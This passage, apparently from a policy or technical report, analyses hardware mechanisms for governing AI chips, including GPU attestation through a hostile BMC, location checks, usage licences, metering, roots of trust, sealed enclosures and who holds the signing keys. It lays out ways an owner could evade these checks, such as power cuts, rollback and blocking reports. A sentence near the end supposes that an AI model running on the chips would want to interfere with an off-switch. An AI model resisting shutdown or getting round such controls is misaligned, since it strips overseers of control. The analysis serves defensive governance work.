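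The mode has also been limited in how many GPUs it can cover. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet work across several GPUs, but NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper already describes versions for eight. Traffic between the eight GPUs is unencrypted on Hopper and encrypted on Blackwell. Eight GPUs make up only one server, and large training runs use thousands of GPUs.

### What outsiders have tested

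Most of these statements come from NVIDIA. A team at IBM Research and Ohio State University did the main independent check, on the H100. The team published its findings in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and a revised account at a 2026 conference, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues). The two papers report largely the same experiments, so they count as one study.

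The researchers assumed an attacker who controls the host and can also change the GPU's settings and firmware through the BMC. In one test, they tried to read all 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control area from the host. About 333,000 returned data in normal mode, compared with only 1,042 in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 locations are for, and the researchers asked it to.

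They also examined the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU and its driver encrypted the contents of the commands they exchanged but left some metadata readable, such as each command's position in the queue. An attacker on the host could watch this metadata to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing it. They reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA.

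| NVIDIA's claim | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| The GPU hides its controls from the host | Largely confirmed, apart from the 1,042 readable locations |
| The GPU encrypts its traffic with the virtual machine | Confirmed for the contents of commands, but not for all the information around them |
| The attestation report reveals the GPU's security settings | The researchers traced the process and describe it the same way |
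| The BMC sees only the card's health | Not established, because the researchers ran these experiments from the host |

The last claim matters most here. A laboratory could test it by taking over the BMC of an H100 server and recording every request the GPU still answers in confidential mode.

### One attestation exchange

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a GPU in a foreign data centre runs approved firmware. NVIDIA's usual procedure sends the request through the host, but a BMC can also request signed measurements over SPDM. This example uses the BMC route because it gives a hostile BMC the most control over the messages.

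1. The regulator's computer generates a random number of at least 128 bits, notes the time and sends the number to the BMC as a challenge.
2. The BMC passes the challenge to the GPU through the HMC.
3. The GPU puts the random number in a report with measurements of its firmware and settings, then signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The BMC sends the report to the regulator.
5. The regulator checks the certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA. The first link is an identity key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at manufacture. According to Nertney, NVIDIA kept no copy of the private half.
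6. The regulator checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for genuine firmware.

The BMC handles the messages twice, in the second and fourth steps. It has several ways to interfere.

| What the BMC does | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|
| Passes everything on unchanged | A valid report |
| Changes a measurement | A signature that does not match the report |
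| Sends a report it saved last month | The wrong random number |
| Gives the challenge to another GPU | A valid report with a different chip's certificate |
| Holds the report for an hour | A valid report that arrives late |
| Discards the challenge or cuts the power | Nothing |

The random number makes a saved report useless. Even if the BMC had stored a billion old reports, the chance that one of them contained the new number would be about 3 in 10^30. But the number has to be unpredictable, because an owner who could guess next month's numbers could put the GPU in an approved state today, collect signed reports for all of them and then change the firmware.

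To catch a substituted GPU, the regulator needs a list of the chips it expects to find. Otherwise, an owner could use one compliant GPU to answer every challenge.

Attestation also lets the regulator detect rollback. The report lists the VBIOS and driver versions, and the measurements cover the fuses that control firmware revocation, so the regulator can reject a GPU that runs an old release. The driver's version matters because, as Gu and colleagues explain, the driver includes some of the GPU's firmware and loads it from the host. A BMC cannot block updates to that firmware by discarding an update package, but an owner can keep using an old driver.

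If an old firmware release had a flaw that let an attacker control the code that produces the GPU's attestation report, the attacker might be able to make the GPU sign false measurements. The 2026 paper describes a partial defence, in which the GPU derives its attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should produce a different key. This wouldn't help against an attacker who took over the genuine code after it had started.

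Sending the request through the host prevents the BMC from controlling individual messages, but the BMC can still reset the GPU or cut its power. An owner also controls the host and can discard the messages there.

### A rule for missing reports

A regulator who receives no answer cannot tell why. The owner may be updating the server, the network may have failed, the GPU may be broken, or an intruder may be blocking the BMC. The owner may also have changed the firmware or sold the GPU to a prohibited buyer.

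The deadline for answering a challenge has to be shorter than the time it takes to restart the GPU with different firmware. If the regulator allows an hour, the owner can run unapproved firmware, wait for a challenge, restart the GPU with approved firmware and then answer truthfully. Honest owners will miss a short deadline more often, so the rule also has to tolerate some misses.

Suppose a regulator challenges each GPU once a day, and an honest owner's GPU misses 1% of challenges at random. Over 30 days, it has about a 0.3% chance of missing three or more. If three misses trigger an investigation, an honest owner of 10,000 GPUs would have to explain about 33 GPUs a month, which is manageable.

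A dishonest owner might hide every GPU for two days a month to stay under the limit. The 10,000 GPUs would then miss about 20,000 challenges, compared with about 3,000 for the honest owner, so the regulator should count misses for the whole data centre as well as for each chip. Real failures can also cause many misses at once, since one broken network switch can disconnect a whole rack. Owners would need a way to report such failures when they happen.

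The rule also has to specify what happens after too many misses. It could require the owner to produce the GPU for inspection within a few days and treat failure to do so as a violation. An owner who has sold the GPU abroad couldn't comply, whatever happened to the BMC. This would be fairer than a fine for silence alone, which would punish honest owners for attacks on their BMCs and give an intruder an easy way to get a competitor into trouble. Accepting the owner's explanation would make the rule useless, because an owner could always blame an intruder.

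### Location checks

A location check adds a stopwatch to the attestation exchange. If the signed reply reaches the server at a known place (the landmark) a time *t* after the challenge left, and *c* is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther away than

distance = *c* × *t* / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 km of the landmark. A GPU smuggled to a site 3,000 km away would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply, so it could not meet a 10-millisecond limit.

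A hostile BMC can make a GPU in a permitted place fail the location check by delaying its reply. Adding 5 milliseconds to the first reply, for example, raises the upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark to about 2,250 km. The BMC cannot help a smuggled GPU pass, because it cannot make the reply arrive sooner. Disturbing the chip's clock would not help, because the landmark measures the time. To make a smuggled GPU pass, the owner would need to steal its key and put the key in a computer near the landmark.

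The route a reply takes inside the server affects how precise the location check can be. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the distance limit, even if the cause is innocent. A signature from the kind of key NVIDIA uses for device identity is 96 bytes long. Sending the signature alone over a 100 kHz I2C bus would take about 8.6 milliseconds, which adds roughly 1,300 km. A design that sent replies this way would be too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring countries. Sending them through the host would be much faster.

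Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years, which makes location checks one of the cheapest proposals. But the estimate covers only collecting the chips' answers, and smugglers are the least likely to let their chips answer. If a BMC blocks every challenge to a smuggled GPU, the GPU looks the same as one stored in a warehouse. A missed check also can't be made up later, because a reply today doesn't show where the chip was last week.

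If the owner reinstalled firmware from before the location function existed, the GPU would not respond to the landmark, which would record another missing response. An attestation report, if the owner allowed one, would show the old firmware version.

### Licences

The guarantees discussed so far leave the GPU running when its reports stop. Under a licence, the GPU needs regular permission to keep running, so an owner who blocks the messages loses the use of the chip. The regulator does not have to work out why the messages stopped.

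The permission is a file signed by the licensing authority, so a BMC cannot forge it without the authority's private key. Chip makers have some experience with similar controls. Ansari notes that the licensing scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features.

The length of a licence is a trade-off between limiting unauthorised use and giving honest owners time to recover from an attack. Suppose the authority refuses to renew the licences for 1,000 eight-GPU servers. With seven-day licences, the owner could still get up to 1,344,000 GPU-hours (8,000 GPUs × 168 hours) before the GPUs stopped. With one-day licences, the most would be 192,000. But if an intruder takes over an honest owner's BMCs and blocks the renewals, one-day licences also leave the owner at most one day, rather than seven, to fix the problem before the GPUs stop.

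At expiry, some designs halt the chip, while another slows it to 1% of its performance. Under the slowdown, the 8,000 GPUs would have the computing power of about 80 normal ones, which is enough to keep testing and repairing the machines but far too little for a large training run.

Resets and power cuts are a greater danger to licences than lost messages. Suppose a GPU has permission for 100 hours of work and records the remaining time once an hour. The BMC could cut the power after 59 minutes, every time. The GPU would restart with 100 hours left, so the owner could use it indefinitely in 59-minute sessions. The GPU can prevent this by deducting each hour before it begins and storing the new total in memory that survives a power cut. An owner who cut the power would then lose the rest of that hour.

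Petrie's off-switch design avoids the problem more strictly by resetting its allowance to zero at every restart. The owner gains nothing from a power cut, but every restart, even for an ordinary update, requires new licences. An intruder who kept restarting the servers could use up licences faster than the authority issued them.

If the GPU gets the date from the host or the BMC, the owner can also turn the clock back to keep using a licence past its expiry date. A clock inside the chip would need its own battery to keep running while the server was off. O'Gara and colleagues discuss clocks and secure power sources as components for these mechanisms. Licences that count operations instead of days don't need a clock.

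If the licence check runs in firmware, an owner could try to roll back to a release without it. Petrie's version consists of thousands of separate circuits, so there is no earlier release to install, and a voltage fault is unlikely to defeat it.

The strongest objection to chips that need permission to keep running is political. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one foreign authority disable their chips. Sharing the decision among several countries might help, but nobody has worked out in detail how to do this.

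### Metering

Missing reports undermine a meter less than a location check, because the meter keeps counting even when no report gets through. Suppose a GPU reports a running total of 40 units of work in January, sends nothing in February and reports a total of 95 in March. The verifier still knows that the GPU did 55 units of work between the two reports. A BMC that blocks reports can only delay this discovery, unless the owner never lets the GPU report again.

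This works only if the total survives a restart. A meter that kept its count in ordinary memory would return to zero whenever the BMC cut the power. A better design would save the count regularly, and the owner could then hide only the work since the last save. Over a month,

hidden time ≤ number of restarts × time between saves

With a save every 10 minutes and five restarts, the owner could hide at most 50 minutes of work, or about 0.1% of the month. An owner who restarted the GPU every nine minutes could hide nearly everything, but this would take about 4,800 restarts. The GPU should therefore count its restarts and include the number in each signed report. An unusually high number would be a warning even if the work total looked normal.

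The H100's existing counters are a weak basis for a meter, and confidential computing mode switches them off. Ansari discusses a stronger design in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if somebody breaks in. Commands from the BMC would also have to pass through this processor, so it could reject or record them, but it could not stop the BMC from cutting the power. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

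Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

### The US Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's location software

The United States may soon require some protection against smuggling on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

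The Act's supporters describe it as a requirement for location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but the committee's text is looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to foreign countries. The mechanism can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and regular audits at the customer's site are one option. ZDNet Korea adds that the Act does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the department can waive some of the rules. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little since.

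A hostile BMC would matter more if the department chose signals from the chip than if it chose audits. An owner could block the signals, and without a shut-off the chip would keep working, so the department would need a rule for missing signals. In an audit, an inspector can count chips without relying on the BMC. Rehman objects that the text does not require surprise visits, so an owner with advance notice could move evidence. The owner could also use that notice to restore the BMC's genuine firmware.

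NVIDIA's position on location software is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview by MIT Technology Review, reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's account is evidence that NVIDIA's engineers think the software is feasible, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA has a finished product, or one that would hold up against an owner who controls the BMC.

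### The guarantees and the four questions

In the table, "D" marks an answer that a manufacturer or researcher has documented, and "R" marks one inferred from the design. Most of the documented answers are NVIDIA's descriptions of its own products.

| Guarantee | Can the BMC forge it? | Can the BMC suppress it? | Can the BMC roll it back? | Can the BMC disturb it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated firmware | No, because the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature (D) | It can withhold updates that arrive through it (R) | Unclear, because NVIDIA does not publish the oldest version each GPU accepts (R) | Perhaps, through voltage faults, but nobody has shown this on a data-centre GPU (R) |
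| Confidential computing mode | It can choose the mode, but the attestation report records the choice (D) | Yes, with a reset or power cut, though the data stays secret (D) | NVIDIA designed the mode to resist this (D) | Perhaps, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks (R) |
| Attestation | No, without the GPU's key or a flaw in the code that signs (D) | Yes (R) | Old firmware appears in the report (D) | Perhaps, if a fault exposes the key or corrupts a check (R) |
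| Location verification | It can make the chip seem farther away but not nearer (R) | Yes, and nobody can repeat a missed check later (R) | Yes, if the GPU accepts firmware without the function (R) | Only by exposing the key (R) |
| Usage licence | No, without the authority's key (R) | Yes, but the chip then stops or slows down (R) | Possibly if the check is in firmware, but not if it is a circuit (R) | Power cuts can restore used time in a poor design (R) |
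| Compute metering | No, if protected hardware counts and signs (R) | It can delay a running total but not erase it (R) | Yes, if the GPU accepts firmware without the meter (R) | Power cuts can hide work done since the last save (R) |

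## Ways to reduce the trust placed in the controller

Most defences available to operators today protect a server's owner from intruders. A verifier who distrusts the owner needs protection that the owner cannot switch off. That protection has to come from inside the GPU or from hardware that someone else has sealed. The table is ordered from the chip outward.

| Defence | Against an intruder | Against the owner |
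|---|---|---|
| Root of trust on the GPU's die | Stops unsigned firmware | Stops unsigned firmware, unless the owner disturbs or opens the chip |
| GPU that refuses privileged commands from the BMC | Makes a stolen BMC password less useful | Can limit the owner too, depending on who may approve the commands |
| External root of trust that measures the BMC's firmware | Reveals altered firmware | Reveals altered firmware, unless the owner modifies the board |
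| Separate network, strong passwords and patches | Block many known attacks | Do very little, because the owner runs them |
| Open-source BMC firmware | Lets more people find and fix flaws | Helps only if the verifier can check which version is installed |
| Sealed enclosure with its own processor | Can block commands, if they pass through that processor | This is its main purpose, but it is still a proposal |

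None of these prevents the owner from cutting the power, so the verifier still needs a rule for missing reports.

### Inside the chip

A root of trust on the GPU's die lets the BMC deliver firmware without anyone having to trust the BMC. Caliptra is an open-source design for such a root of trust. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Manufacturers can build Caliptra into processors, GPUs, network adapters and drives, and the scope of version 2.0 also includes BMC chips.

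The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes two modes. In the fuller one, a chip starts like this:

1. When the power comes on, Caliptra's permanent code is among the first to run.
2. Another part of the server, "typically a BMC-like component", sends Caliptra its firmware.
3. Caliptra checks the signatures, records a hash of the firmware and starts it.
4. The chip fetches its remaining firmware through PLDM, and Caliptra has to authorise each piece.

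A hostile BMC could send the wrong file or nothing, but it could not make Caliptra accept unsigned code. Altered firmware also could not pass as the original in an attestation report, because Caliptra derives its signing keys partly from hashes of the code. The keys also depend on the chip's debugging state, which is useful because several of NVIDIA's published firmware flaws involved unsafe debugging access.

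Caliptra's own firmware needs two signatures, one from the chip's maker and one from its owner. If the owner's key is fixed in the chip's fuses, Caliptra will not start firmware that the owner has not signed. This protects the owner if someone steals the maker's signing key. It also lets the owner block an update that adds a governance function, so a regulator would need another way to make the owner accept the update.

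Caliptra's specification considers some attacks by people with physical access to the chip, including voltage faults, but excludes those that open the chip's package. It strongly recommends countermeasures against faults but leaves the physical design to the manufacturer. A verifier therefore cannot assume that a chip with Caliptra would resist a voltage attack like PMFault, and would have to test the finished product.

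There is better evidence for Caliptra's design than for most closed products. Anyone can read the code, and the security consultancy NCC Group (2023) assessed an early version for Microsoft. According to Bryankel, outside companies also check each release with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a circuit behaves as specified. Bryankel claims broad adoption but doesn't name a GPU that contains Caliptra, and NVIDIA's role as a founder doesn't show that its GPUs contain it.

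Size is unlikely to be an obstacle. Bryankel gives a total of 1,640,145 logic gates, which at about four transistors per gate is 6.6 million transistors, or less than 0.01% of the 80 billion in an H100. Development time is a bigger concern, because new chips take years to develop and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the circuit design for version 2.1 only in October 2025.

A root of trust checks firmware, but the BMC can also send commands to the GPU. In confidential computing mode, the H100 closes the management paths that might reach a customer's data. A GPU could keep them closed in every mode and still let the BMC read temperatures, cap power, request a reset and deliver updates. Any command that could weaken a security guarantee, such as one to unlock debugging or switch off confidential computing mode, would need a signature that the GPU checks itself.

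Whether this restrains the owner depends on whose signature the GPU accepts. If the owner can sign, the rule stops only an intruder who has the BMC's password but not the owner's key. If only the chip maker can sign, the rule also restrains the owner, but engineers would have to wait for approval before diagnosing a broken GPU. A compromise would be to let the owner unlock debugging but have every later attestation report show that this was done.

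The chips also need to authenticate each other. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting AI models, calls for accelerators to do this before exchanging data, without relying on the host. The host or BMC then could not introduce an impostor device, though it could still interrupt the exchange.

### Measuring the BMC's firmware

An external root of trust (eRoT) beside the BMC can do more than decide whether its firmware may start. It can also tell a verifier which firmware the BMC has. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes this for the switch tray of a GB200 rack, which contains the chips that link the rack's GPUs. The exchange works as follows:

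1. The verifier logs in to the BMC through Redfish and downloads the certificates for the BMC's eRoT.
2. The verifier generates a random number and requests the eRoT's measurements.
3. The BMC passes the request to the eRoT as an SPDM message carried by MCTP.
4. The eRoT signs the random number along with measurements of both stored copies of the BMC's firmware and of its own firmware.
5. The BMC makes the signed result available, and the verifier downloads it.
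6. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values.

The BMC carries the evidence about itself but cannot forge it, because only the eRoT has the signing key. If the BMC discards the request, the verifier can try a second route through the tray's operating system. On that route, the BMC generates the random number if the verifier doesn't supply one. The verifier should always supply it, because a hostile BMC that chose the number could reuse an old report.

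For the comparison in the last step, NVIDIA publishes a signed file of correct values with each firmware package. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no published value. The published values apply only when both stored copies are identical, so an honest owner may fail the comparison halfway through an update.

| What has happened to the BMC | What the verifier sees |
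|---|---|
| Somebody has installed altered firmware | Measurements that do not match |
| The owner has gone back to an old release | A match with the old release, which the verifier can reject |
| The approved firmware has an undiscovered flaw | A match |
| An intruder has loaded code into the BMC's memory since it started | A match |
| Somebody has added an administrator account | Probably a match, because accounts are settings and not part of the firmware image |
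| An implant changes data on its way from the flash to the BMC | Possibly a match, because the flash itself is unchanged |
| The BMC has discarded the request | No report |

The problems in the third and fourth rows are the most serious for an owner worried about intruders. CVE-2024-54085, the login flaw that CISA lists as exploited, was in AMI's genuine MegaRAC firmware, so measurements of a vulnerable controller would have matched the published values before, during and after an attack.

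Restarting the BMC regularly would remove code that exists only in its memory. The eRoT would have to force the restart, because a compromised BMC could fake it. With a daily restart, an intruder would have to break in again every day to keep access, but breaking in might be easy if the owner had not fixed the flaw the intruder used before.

The verifier also needs to know how much of the firmware the measurements cover. The root of trust on Supermicro's X13SEM-F checked only the bootloaders, so the board ran an altered kernel. Measurements that covered only the bootloaders would still have matched the expected values.

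An owner can attack the eRoT physically. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with reasonable skill can bypass a separate root-of-trust chip by attaching a device to the wires to the flash memory, but the owner would have to open and modify every server by hand. The risk of this attack is one reason to put the root of trust inside the chip it protects.

For governance, measuring the BMC mainly helps by making its unsigned sensor readings more believable. If the measurements match a release that the verifier trusts, an owner can falsify the readings only by exploiting a flaw in that release, changing the contents of memory or modifying the board. This is still weaker evidence than a signature from the GPU, and the HMC between the GPUs and the BMC would need to be measured too.

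The verifier must also decide whose certificates to trust. The programme for the October 2026 Open Compute Project summit, on the CHIPS Alliance website, includes a talk by Google and AMD engineers about letting data-centre operators install their own identity certificates through SPDM. That would make operators less dependent on the manufacturers. A regulator should still require the manufacturer's certificate, because an owner could issue its own certificate to a device that only imitates a GPU.

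### Protecting the management network

The NSA and CISA guidance of 2023 deals mostly with how people run BMCs. As Industrial Cyber summarises it, operators should:

- Replace default passwords and give each administrator a separate account.
- Put BMCs on an isolated network, limit which machines can reach them and restrict their internet access.
- Check for BMC updates every month or quarter.
- Inspect the firmware regularly for unexpected changes.
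- Maintain unused BMCs too, because somebody may connect one by accident.

CISA says that organizations often overlook passwords, updates and network separation. It also warns that ordinary security software does not protect against a compromised BMC. Neither does attestation by the host's Trusted Platform Module, which may not receive any information about the BMC's firmware.

Isolation would have protected many servers from CVE-2024-54085, because an attacker has to reach the BMC before bypassing its login. BMCs should also be isolated from one another, to prevent an attack from spreading as in Eclypsium's shutdown scenario. Management traffic normally runs between an administrator's computer and each BMC, so the network can usually block traffic between BMCs without disrupting work.

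Patching takes longer to help, because owners who check for updates each month won't find AMI's fix until the server maker has passed it on. Eclypsium advises owners to start by listing their BMCs and firmware versions, which at least shows them which servers to isolate while they wait.

Owners who run OpenBMC can avoid some of this delay by fixing the code themselves, if they have the skills and the server accepts their build. They can also remove features they don't need and compile the software with the memory protections that NVIDIA's team found missing from MegaRAC. Open code can still have flaws or risky settings, such as the password-free access from the host that Moore described.

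None of these measures restrains the owner, who can log in to the isolated network, postpone a patch, or add a few lines to OpenBMC that halve every power reading. Open code is easier to alter this way than a closed product, unless the server accepts only builds signed by someone other than the owner.

OpenBMC would be more useful to a verifier if it were combined with an eRoT. The verifier could study the published code, compile it and compare the result with the eRoT's measurements. This requires the same code to produce an identical file every time, which takes some care in the build process. The verifier would then know what the BMC's approved software does without having to trust a vendor's description.

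Regulators could still have reason to require basic hardening. It would make honest owners less likely to miss reports because of an attack, so a regulator could investigate after fewer missed reports. Requiring an isolated network with independent records of who connected to it would also make it harder for an owner to blame an unknown intruder.

### Sealed enclosures and FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, called FlexHEG, for cases where the owner is the adversary. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor like the one Ansari discusses for metering. This processor could sign a claim such as "this model used less than a given amount of computation" without revealing the model, and could also block work that breaks a rule.

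A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), this is enough to verify past work. If the system has to prevent future misuse, the enclosure must also respond to tampering by destroying its keys or disabling the chip. A battery would keep the enclosure's sensors working while the server is off, so a BMC could not disable them by cutting the power.

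Petrie and Aarne discuss the BMC as a possible guarantee processor. In some servers it is on a removable module, already has power readings and matters less to the GPUs' performance than other components, so replacing it would be relatively simple. But the GPUs' data doesn't pass through it, so its "data readings may be easier for an attacker to spoof". The owner could also swap the original module back in, so the enclosure would have to cover the replacement.

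They think the network adapter is more promising, because it handles the data GPUs exchange with other servers. But on an eight-GPU server, the BMC sends its commands through the HMC, not the adapter. A guarantee processor in the adapter would therefore miss an attempt by the BMC to change a GPU's firmware or settings. Petrie and colleagues' general design gives the guarantee processor access to all instructions going to the chip, which would have to include those on the management connections.

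A larger enclosure could hold a whole server tray or rack, including the BMC, which would prevent the owner from replacing the BMC or attaching a device to its flash memory. But the BMC would still need a network connection, and the owner could use a firmware flaw to take control of it without touching the seal. The enclosure would therefore also have to filter the BMC's traffic. O'Gara and colleagues note that most tamper protection covers individual components, while risks also exist at the connections between them.

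Larger enclosures are also harder to maintain, because technicians cannot open them to repair a failed part. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, an enclosure with eight GPUs has a 66% chance (0.95^8) of getting through a year without a failure, but a rack of 72 has about a 2.5% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the system can keep running after a few failures.

A hostile BMC could exploit sensors that disable the chip when they detect tampering. Petrie and colleagues want to keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But Petrie and Aarne suggest sensors for unusual temperatures and voltages, and the BMC controls the fans and may control a voltage regulator. An intruder might be able to overheat the enclosure until the tamper response destroyed the GPUs. The designers would have to set the sensors' limits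 beyond any temperature or voltage the BMC could cause, or put cooling and power under separate control.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspecting a random sample of the enclosures around monitoring devices, so that inspectors would not have to open every one. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 enclosures and the owner has tampered with 50. Inspecting 60 at random gives about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 50. If the owner has tampered with only five, the chance falls to 27%. Random inspection is therefore likely to detect cheating on the scale of a large training run but likely to miss a few altered machines.

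The same work proposes placing monitoring devices outside the chips, for example to record samples of the traffic between servers. An owner might fear that such a device would steal secrets, so the proposal recommends that both sides examine the devices and that the owner be able to limit what they send out. An external recorder would not depend on the BMC, but it would miss computation that stays inside one server.

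It is unclear how well any of these enclosures would withstand an attack by a government. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under the main US standard for cryptographic hardware, and none of them is an AI accelerator. They think that governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attack that takes a week of laboratory work per enclosure would be of little use to someone with 10,000 GPUs.

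They also estimate that new accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier. If manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, the older chips would be displaced between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they are interested in parts that can be added to existing servers.

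### Who should hold the keys

A secure GPU or enclosure still has to accept updates, and perhaps licences, from somebody. Petrie and colleagues would allow anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states to set the rules. They also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would solve the problem of owners who refuse updates, but it would also let whoever signs the updates stop the chips by withholding one, even if the chips had no shutdown command.

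Supporters of outside control argue that governments cannot rely on physical access to every data centre. Petrie expects companies to put chips in places with limited oversight, where people might steal or divert them. An off-switch would still work there. It would also let governments respond quickly if a common way of developing AI turned out to be dangerous. Petrie earlier proposed building the switch into firmware, which would be the fastest option because existing chips already have the necessary security hardware.

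The objection is that a saboteur, possibly an AI model, could use stolen keys. Ma, Forzani and colleagues note that most hardware proposals are designed to stop people who should not have the chips, not an AI model already running on them. Such a model would have its own incentive to interfere with an off-switch.

This became a diplomatic dispute in 2025. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied the allegation, and within a week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that its GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit such features,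 and distinguished them from optional software that the user controls.

NVIDIA had a strong commercial interest in this position, because Chinese customers would hesitate to buy a chip that a foreign government could disable. The security argument does not depend on that interest, and the record of BMC flaws supports it. Unauthorized users have repeatedly gained access through features that give remote administrators extensive control.

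However, the statement does not settle whether NVIDIA could stop its GPUs. NVIDIA holds the key that signs their firmware, so it could release firmware that stops them from running. But owners decide whether to install it, so it would not work as a kill switch. Owners can avoid a governance update in the same way, and a rule that removed this choice would give China's regulator a better reason for its suspicion.

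Chinese officials also cannot easily check NVIDIA's denial, because the company's firmware is closed and encrypted. An open root of trust such as Caliptra would let them inspect one important part of a chip's design, but they would still have to confirm that the factory had built it as published. For guarantee processors, Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing scans of randomly chosen chips with the open design. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree.

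Splitting the signing key among several parties would reduce the power of each. Suppose that *n* parties each hold a key and a licence needs signatures from *t* of them. A thief needs *t* keys to issue a false licence, while *n* − *t* + 1 parties can stop every chip by refusing to sign. With five parties:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
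| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Raising *t* protects against theft but makes it easier for a few parties to shut everyone down. Three of five is a reasonable balance only if the parties are independent. If three of them were close allies, the other two would have no protection from either danger.

Regulators can avoid much of this dispute if they only want to verify what chips are doing, because attestation, location checks and metering do not require anyone outside the data centre to be able to stop a chip. If an owner withheld reports, the regulator would have to rely on inspections, penalties or a ban on further sales. These measures are slower than an off-switch, but an attacker who stole the regulator's credentials could not use them to shut down GPUs.
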